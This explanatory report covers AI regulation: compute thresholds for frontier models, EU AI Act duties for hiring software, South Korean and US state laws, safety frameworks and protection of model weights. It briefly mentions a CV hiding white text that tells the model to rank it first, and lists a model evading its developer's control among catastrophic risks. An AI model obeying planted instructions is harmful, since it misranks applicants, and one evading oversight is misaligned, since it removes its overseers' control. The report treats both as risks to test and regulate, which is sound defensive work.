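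This is a serious problem for the American laws. Anthropic itself is probably still a large frontier developer, since its statement that "most" Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs suggests that at least one exceeded that threshold. But some duties apply to individual models. New York requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a Claude model below the threshold doesn't legally count as one, however capable it is. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that relying on 10^26 alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

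Part of the explanation is that developers have found more efficient ways to train models. Reinforcement learning also improves a model a great deal after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024. The laboratories turned towards reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, but this is weak evidence that it caused the faster progress.

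Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If that is right, the proposal is hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors.

The investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that a bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The objection has some merit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Even more would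 exceed 10^25. However, a revenue test like the one in the state laws would spare most start-ups the heaviest duties.

A lower computing threshold would still go out of date. As algorithms improve, a dangerous capability takes less computing to produce, and as chips get cheaper, ordinary companies can afford more computing. A fixed threshold will therefore tend to cover more harmless models and miss more dangerous ones.

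### Alternatives to compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories base shared safety limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A legislature could also use perplexity to define which models a law covers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

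But perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning either, as Kaplan points out. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Kaplan also warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks. And companies measure perplexity on different texts, so a regulator would have to impose a common test before it could compare their results.

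Testing what a model can do is more direct, since these laws are trying to regulate capability, but the result depends on how much effort the tester puts in. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could end the test early.

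METR's researchers also report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A developer can plan its compute before a training run, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would not know at the start whether the law was going to apply.

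A legislature could also regulate by company instead of by model, covering every advanced model from any developer whose revenue or research spending exceeds some amount. This would include the efficient Claude models that a compute threshold misses, and authorities could use a company's accounts to check whether it is covered. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has many customers, and the state laws base a company's duties this year on its revenue last year. Spending on computing, the test in New York's repealed version, is closer to the activity that creates the risk. However, a fixed sum buys more computing every year, so that test would go out of date too.

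The EU's combination seems the most workable of these options. A compute threshold tells developers early that they are probably covered, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it. Designation still requires evidence of the model's capabilities, so the difficulties with testing remain. New York's definition of a frontier model doesn't allow for such designations. Its regulator can recommend changes to the act in annual reports starting in January 2028, which is slow when the leading models change every few months.

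### How a deployer becomes a developer

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that only uses AI can acquire a developer's duties without training a model. The Commission's draft guidelines describe three ways this happens.

1. Rebranding. The organisation puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency might license a CV sorter, for instance, and offer it to clients under the agency's brand. A contract between the two companies can allocate the duties differently.
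2. Substantial modification. The organisation changes a high-risk system in a way that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects whether it meets the legal requirements. An employer that retrains the CV sorter on its own past hires may well have done this, since the developer's earlier tests for bias no longer describe the system.
3. Repurposing. The organisation takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose. The obvious case is an employer that tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

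When an employer repurposes a chatbot for hiring, the employer's legal role depends largely on what the chatbot's developer wrote. If the developer's documents present the chatbot as suitable for any business task, it probably counts as high-risk already, and the employer remains a deployer. But if they clearly and consistently exclude hiring, the employer becomes the developer of a high-risk system and may have trouble meeting its new duties. Article 25 normally requires the original developer to share information and technical access with whoever takes over, but not if it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. An employer should therefore read the vendor's exclusions before a manager tries the chatbot on job applications.

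Commission guidance from 2025 suggests that a company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the developer of the modified model if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 8×10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

New York reaches a similar result by defining a frontier developer by how much computing the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's enormous model seems to fall outside that definition. The Illinois General Assembly's wording is less clear, because it refers to training a frontier model with enough computing without specifying whose computing counts.

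### How the laws reach foreign companies

These laws all apply to foreign companies as well as local ones. Cooley explains that the AI Act covers organisations anywhere that place AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A Melbourne recruitment firm that ranks candidates for an employer in Dublin could be covered even if its software runs entirely in Australia, because the employer uses the ranking in Ireland.

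New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment, so selling access to a single New York customer appears to be enough. Illinois uses almost the same wording to require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

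South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. Larger foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country as a contact for the authorities. The triggers in the enforcement decree include total annual revenue of 1 trillion won, or an average of a million South Korean users a day. A foreign company can therefore need a representative even if none of its models comes near 10^26 operations.

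## Duties for high-risk systems, from design to use

The CV sorter from the earlier examples is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The software firm that sells it, as the developer, has most of the duties, which begin at design and continue after the sale. The employer, as the deployer, has fewer. Both sets of duties apply from 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the act's current text with the changes marked.

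### Risk management

Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. The developer must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and revise the analysis as information comes in from customers. The CV sorter, for example, might rank women below equally qualified men or misread foreign degrees. The process must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter using the scores to set starting salaries when the firm never intended that use.

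The firm should design a risk out of the product where technically feasible before turning to controls and warnings. For example, if the software marks people down for career gaps, the firm should stop it from using gaps before considering a warning in the manual.

The firm's records should list each risk, the measure the firm chose to address it and the risk that remains. They also need to include results from tests run before the sale, judged against metrics and thresholds that the firm set in advance. A firm that chooses its metric after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the product look fair.

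This step tends to fail at the final judgement, when someone must decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". The act doesn't define how much unfairness is acceptable in a ranking of job applicants, and the person deciding usually works for the company that wants to sell the product.

### Data quality and bias testing

A CV sorter typically learns from old applications and employers' decisions about them. *Article 10* of the act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires this data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where customers will use the product, so applications to London banks would be a poor basis for ranking nurses in Portugal.

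The developer must document where the data came from, how staff cleaned and labelled it, and what gaps remain. It must also examine its assumptions about what the data measures, which is probably the most revealing part of the file for hiring software. Records of past hires show whom managers chose, and those people may not have been the best at the job. If managers overlooked good female candidates, software that accurately predicts those managers' choices will overlook such candidates too.

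The developer must then look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The act prescribes no particular test. One common method compares how often each group gets through:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose the job's 400 applicants are 250 men and 150 women, and the 30 applications the recruiter reads come from 22 men and 8 women.

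- Men: 22 ÷ 250 = 8.8%
- Women: 8 ÷ 150 = 5.3%
- Impact ratio: 5.3 ÷ 8.8 = about 0.6

US federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The AI Act has no equivalent figure, so the developer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

A single vacancy is weak evidence of bias, though, because a ranking that ignored sex would put eight or fewer women in the top 30 about one time in seven. If the same result occurred in 20 vacancies of this size, chance would not plausibly explain it. Bias against small groups is even harder to detect. If 12 of the 400 applicants have a disability, a fair ranking would leave all 12 out of the top 30 almost 40% of the time. An employer with a few vacancies a year therefore can't do much bias testing alone, and a developer with many customers is better placed to do it.

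However, the developer may not know applicants' ethnicity or health. EU data protection law treats both as special-category data and strictly limits their use. Sex and age are not in this category, so bias against women or older people is easier to test for. The act has always let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data, as an exception, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI.

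The conditions are strict. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, record its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It also can't share the data with other parties. This ban protects applicants, but it appears to stop an employer from sending ethnicity data to the developer, which could have combined it with other customers' data to get a large enough sample.

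Several European civil society groups warn in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* that the wider permission could make the use of highly sensitive data routine in AI development. The worry is reasonable, but a company that can't measure ethnic bias will struggle to correct it, and the conditions seem narrow enough to keep such use an exception.

Some bias tests need no sensitive data about real people. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put names associated with different races and sexes on more than 500 CVs and had language models match them to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. A developer can run a test like this before selling its software. The test detects only bias triggered by names, so the software might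 still mark people down for attending a women's college or living in a particular district.

New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty to test for bias can also achieve very little. The city requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tool. The AI Act handles this better, since a developer that exempts its own system has to register it. But the Act doesn't make anyone publish bias results, and developers have to give employers their results for specific groups only "when appropriate". An employer should probably ask for those results before signing a contract.

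### Technical documentation, logs and instructions

The developer writes the technical documentation before selling the system, keeps it up to date and retains it for ten years. The documentation should contain enough for an authority to judge whether the system meets every requirement. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Documentation easily goes out of date when the firm builds its sorter on another company's model, because the model may change without the firm knowing exactly how. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the model's supplier will provide. The firm should make sure this agreement includes notice of model updates, or its test results may soon no longer apply to the product.

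Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the act lists the minimum a log must contain, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring software, so the developer has to decide what is relevant. A useful log would contain the version of the model, the job criteria, each applicant's score and rank, and whether the recruiter opened the application or changed its position. If the log contains only scores, nobody will be able to work out why the same CV ranked 12th in March and 90th in April.

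The instructions for the employer must cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, and the oversight measures. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs, if the system includes tools for this. The employer's duties largely consist of following these instructions, so vague instructions weaken the protection at every later stage. For example, "Recruiters should exercise judgement" is almost useless, whereas an employer can follow "Recruiters should read at least 20 applications from outside the top 30" and an inspector can check that it was done.

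### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

There is good evidence that this tendency affects hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the system had no racial preference. When the system favoured one race, they favoured that race too, up to 90% of the time. Some remained vulnerable to the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

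A professional recruiter with a real vacancy might be more careful than the participants in this experiment, or more hurried. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. This suggests that awareness helps but leaves much of the problem in place. That is worrying because awareness is the act's specific remedy for automation bias.

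*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for automation bias between developers and deployers as asymmetric. Developers have to enable awareness of the bias, but many of its causes are in the deployer's workplace. A developer of recruitment software can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a recruiter more than ten minutes for 30 applications or prevent a manager from asking why the recruiter keeps disagreeing with the software.

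Ranking also creates a problem that recruiters can't solve by being more careful. They can't override a mistake they don't see, and the wrongly rejected applicants are among the 370 outside the top 30. Effective oversight therefore has to include reading a random sample of those 370 applications.

A low override rate is ambiguous too, since the software may be good or the recruiters may be approving whatever it recommends. An employer can find out which by planting errors in a test ranking, for example by moving ten strong applications to the bottom and ten weak ones to the top, then counting how many the recruiters catch. The act doesn't require this test, but it would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

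For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule doesn't apply to hiring software. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published practical guidance on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

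### Accuracy, security and quality management

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer has to state in the instructions. Accuracy is hard to define for a CV sorter, because the employer can see how well the people it hired are doing, but nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done. A firm that advertises 92% accuracy may only mean that its software matches past recruiters' decisions, biases included, 92% of the time. The instructions should state what the software was built to predict.

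A related problem can arise if the product continues to learn after it is sold. It may learn from the people it helped to select, and so reinforce the patterns in its earlier selections. The act requires the developer to eliminate this "feedback loop" or reduce it as far as possible.

Security covers both attacks on the training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first. The firm should include such CVs in its tests and record how many succeed.

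The quality management system in Article 17 connects all this work through written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reporting, and a statement of who is responsible for what. A small company can have a simpler system than a large one. For software, the hardest part is probably managing changes. A firm that updates its product every week needs a way to decide whether each update is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. If the product continues to learn after it is sold, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

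### Conformity assessment, registration and monitoring

The developer of a CV sorter carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The same procedure applies to every use listed in Annex III except biometrics.

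The developer of a biometric system can also do its own assessment, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments.

Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but it often means nobody independent looks at the product until someone complains. The Commission can require outside assessment for hiring and the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Hiring seems a good candidate for outside assessment eventually, since rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

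Next, the developer registers itself and the system in an EU database. An employer that is a public authority must register too, and can't use a system that isn't listed there. Private employers don't have to register.

After the sale, the developer collects and analyses information on how the product performs, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start. Monitoring is likely to fail where customers have no reason to share data, so the developer may need to write data-sharing into its contracts. If the developer has reason to think the product breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines.

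### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Authority" should mean that a recruiter can reject the ranking without a manager's permission. The employer should record who oversees the system, what training they had and how often they disagreed with its output.

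An employer that controls the input data must make sure that data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a manager tells the software to look for "recent graduates", any resulting age bias comes from the employer, and the developer's tests won't have detected it.

If the employer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. Stopping is hard with 400 applications waiting, and an employer without a plan for handling them by hand will be tempted to decide that the risk is not serious enough to act on.

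The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. In some countries, a rejected applicant may have longer than that to bring a discrimination claim. The developer must keep its technical documents for ten years, so a court could have a full description of how the software was supposed to work but no record of how it treated the applicant.

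Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the workers it will affect and their representatives. For a CV sorter, these workers would include staff applying for internal vacancies. The employer must also tell all applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. The act doesn't prescribe the wording, so a sentence in the job advertisement may be enough. Article 86 separately lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, which may include a rejection.

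Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and organisations using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess its CV sorter, but an ordinary private employer would not. Using AI for credit scoring would require a bank to assess that system, but not its hiring software.

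The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could do them, how human oversight will work, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation sends the results to the authority. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. This saves work, but a developer in another country may know nothing about the people who apply for jobs at this council.

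### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It mainly changed the timetable.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
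| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
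| The act's original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |

The delay doesn't cover everything a recruitment product might do. If the firm adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, the duty to tell them they are talking to a machine already applies.

Besides the new permission to use sensitive data, the regulation made other substantive changes. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Public bodies and others that must do a fundamental rights impact assessment can reuse parts of the impact assessment they did under data protection law. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized now get some of the relief given to those companies, including the simplified documentation form.

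The biggest change for industry is that AI in machines will mostly come under the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028. AlgorithmWatch objects in a joint analysis that machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas AI in a factory can also set the pace of work or monitor employees. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify other products for which existing safety law is strict enough to replace parts of the act.

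The requirements for the CV sorter have barely changed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* concludes that the delay gives companies more time but does not materially reduce the work.

### The missing standards

The delay was due partly to late standards and partly to member states being slow to set up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the act. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the second problem more serious, because companies can show compliance without standards but the act can't work without anyone to enforce it.

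That is legally correct, but the standards may matter more to a small software firm. The only harmonised standard finished by October 2026 is on quality management. It should help the firm organise its procedures, but it doesn't cover how to measure bias in a ranking or how to test whether recruiters are paying attention. Until standards on those subjects are published, the firm has to devise its own methods and explain why they are adequate.

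If the standards bodies miss their deadlines and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable period, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. Developers that follow these are presumed to comply, just as they are with a harmonised standard. But the specifications are less voluntary, because a developer that ignores them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but a company can't use that as a defence. If a standard on bias appears in autumn 2027, developers will have only a few weeks to apply it.

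### South Korea and Colorado

The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act already apply. The act regulates "high-impact" AI, a category close to the EU's high-risk systems, and lists hiring and loan screening as examples of decisions that can significantly affect a person's rights. A company unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the science ministry to decide.

Under the Korean act, the company must have a risk management plan, a plan for protecting users, human supervision, and documents showing that it has done these things. It must also be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the general nature of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. The act asks companies only to make an effort to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and it doesn't require a conformity assessment before sale, so it is much lighter than the EU's regime.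 The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or provide products and services using it, so an employer that only uses a CV sorter may have few duties of its own.

Colorado's act of May 2024 was the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer would have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. It would also have had to tell rejected applicants the reasons, let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. The last two rights go further than the EU's notice to applicants.

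Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, giving lawmakers another session to revise it. Summaries of the 2024 text may no longer describe the law, so anyone hiring in Colorado should check the current statute and its start date.

### The argument over the EU's rules

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". Her Verfassungsblog article *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its problems are in its design, which a later deadline can't fix. Notified bodies are scarce. The standards are supposed to work across very different fields, but one that suits healthcare may be close to meaningless in law enforcement. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting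 for one at the end of 2027. Raposo adds that unclear rules don't protect fundamental rights, because they favour whoever can afford the most lawyers. The Good Lobby (2026) similarly suggests that the amendments may have made a complicated law even more complicated.

AlgorithmWatch and its partners defend the original rules in an analysis that predates Raposo's article but effectively answers it. They think the EU should never have reopened the act, and that companies needed guidance, timely standards and properly funded enforcement. They point out that AI is already in use in workplaces, schools and public services, so every month of delay leaves people unprotected. They also complain that the EU made the changes without a proper impact assessment, and fear that companies will treat the period before any new law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

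Both sides agree that the delay alone solves nothing, but they disagree about whether the duties are excessive. For the CV sorter, the duties don't seem excessive. A careful developer would do nearly everything the act requires of it anyway, and the employer couldn't do those things in its place. The shortage of notified bodies doesn't affect the CV sorter, because the developer does its own assessment.

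Raposo's complaint about standards is much stronger. A bias test for software that ranks job applicants has little in common with one for software that reads X-rays, and a standard broad enough to cover both will probably leave the difficult choices to each company. That is a reason to write a specific test for hiring software, with a stated measure and a minimum sample size, but not to ask less of the firms that sell the software.

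## Safety frameworks, risk assessment and security for frontier developers

Frontier developers mostly write their own safety requirements, whereas a firm that sells a CV-sorting tool in the EU has to meet requirements written by legislators. California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The EU reaches a similar result through binding duties and a voluntary code of practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus forming around this approach and lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

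### What a safety framework contains

A developer writing the part of its framework on cyberattacks could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template that draws mainly on the EU's code.

The developer first decides which risks are severe enough to track. The three state laws only require it to track "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

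- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as theft or murder, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A framework could satisfy all three state laws and still ignore incidents the size of the Medicare portal breach, which did far too little harm for those laws to cover. The EU's code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it adds harmful manipulation of people and calls for developers to look for other large-scale risks.

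Next the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to pose a serious risk. For cyberattacks, the threshold might be that the model can break into a well-defended company network in at least half of its attempts, without human help.

The developer then tests the model. If the test has ten break-in exercises, a model that succeeds half the time on average will score below five in about 38% of test rounds by chance. A developer that waits for five successes before acting will therefore often miss a dangerous model. If it acts at three, it will miss that model only about 5% of the time, but it will sometimes take unnecessary precautions with a weaker one. In a later version of the template, METR (2025) includes such safety margins, along with open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

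When a model reaches the threshold, the developer must take precautions. It might offer the model's hacking abilities only to security firms it has vetted, monitor other accounts for signs of an attack, and protect the model more heavily against theft. The developer should choose these precautions before it has a finished model and a launch date, because after that it will be easy to find reasons why weaker ones are enough.

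A useful framework names the person or committee who decides whether to release the model, lists the evidence they must see, and explains what happens if the safety staff disagree. The state laws require the developer to describe how it reviews its tests and precautions before a release, but let it choose who decides.

Finally, the framework needs a revision schedule. All three states require a review at least once a year, but that is probably too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year.

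### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. Besides the steps above, they include how the developer uses recognised standards and outside assessors, secures model weights, responds to safety incidents, governs itself internally and manages the risks of using its own models internally. New York and Illinois use almost the same list.

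However, the two laws introduce the list with different wording. California's final law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, though an earlier draft, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A court might give those two words little weight, but New York's regulator can also write rules to implement the act and consider additional publication requirements, so it has some way to deal with vague frameworks.

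The same Californian draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. California's legislators dropped this requirement, but Illinois has since adopted one that starts earlier. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois act as the first American law to require such audits.

All three laws also require a transparency report whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outsiders took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare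 models.

Developers don't have to produce a transparency report for a model that only their own staff use. This gap is significant because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst risks, such as a model evading its developer's control, don't depend on a public release. The laws partly fill the gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can specify a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

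Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. To operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, a large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year.

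The Illinois act delays the framework duty until 1 January 2028 but does not delay the duties to produce transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Both therefore seem to start on 1 January 2027, a year before the law requires the framework that the risk assessments are supposed to follow.

In all three states, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil rather than criminal penalty. A promise the company chose to make therefore becomes legally binding once it is in the framework.

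### The EU's duties and code of practice

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, though openly released models can be exempt from these two duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

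These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, access a model or order its recall began a year later.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how to assess a systemic risk, which the act covers only briefly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's duties.

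Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable", as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* sets out. Each company defines what is acceptable, but must justify its definition to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. Such a forecast would give a regulator time to prepare, but the state laws don't require one.

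The EU and the states also differ in who can read the framework. The EU's AI Office receives the full text, normally unredacted, within five business days of the company approving it, while the public gets at most a summary. In California, anyone can read the published framework, but the state has no automatic right to see the parts the company redacted.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
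|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies that sign the code |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Ten subjects | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Risk tiers, tests, precautions, responsibilities and forecasts |
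| Publication | Framework on the company's website | Same as California | Same as California | Summary where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Changes | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Review at least every 12 months; send updates to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential summaries to the state emergency management agency | Risk assessment during development; no separate report |
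| Redactions | Allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security; keep the original for five years | Same as California | Same, but the auditor sees the original | Allowed in the public summary |
| Breaking one's own framework | Civil penalty | Civil penalty | Civil penalty | No separate breach, but possible evidence of breaching the act |

A developer could meet the requirements of all four regimes with one framework that covers the ten American subjects in the detail New York requires, and adds manipulation and the forecasts for the EU. The EU's treatment of internal use is less clear. Signatories have to assess risks throughout a model's development, but the act mainly concerns models that reach the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it.

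### Protecting weights and development environments

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't get the copy back, which is why crossing a threshold for dangerous capabilities usually triggers stronger security as well as limits on use.

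The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about three months, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

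The state laws require a framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from insiders and outsiders. The weights of a popular chatbot probably count as unreleased if users can reach the model only through the developer's servers. But the laws set no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing mediocre security.

The EU's code is more demanding. Signatories have to set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including criminals outside the company and disloyal staff. The code lists measures such as recording every device that holds the weights, encrypting them, limiting who can access them and having outsiders test the defences. It exempts a model if a more capable one is already free for anyone to download, since few people would have reason to steal the weaker model.

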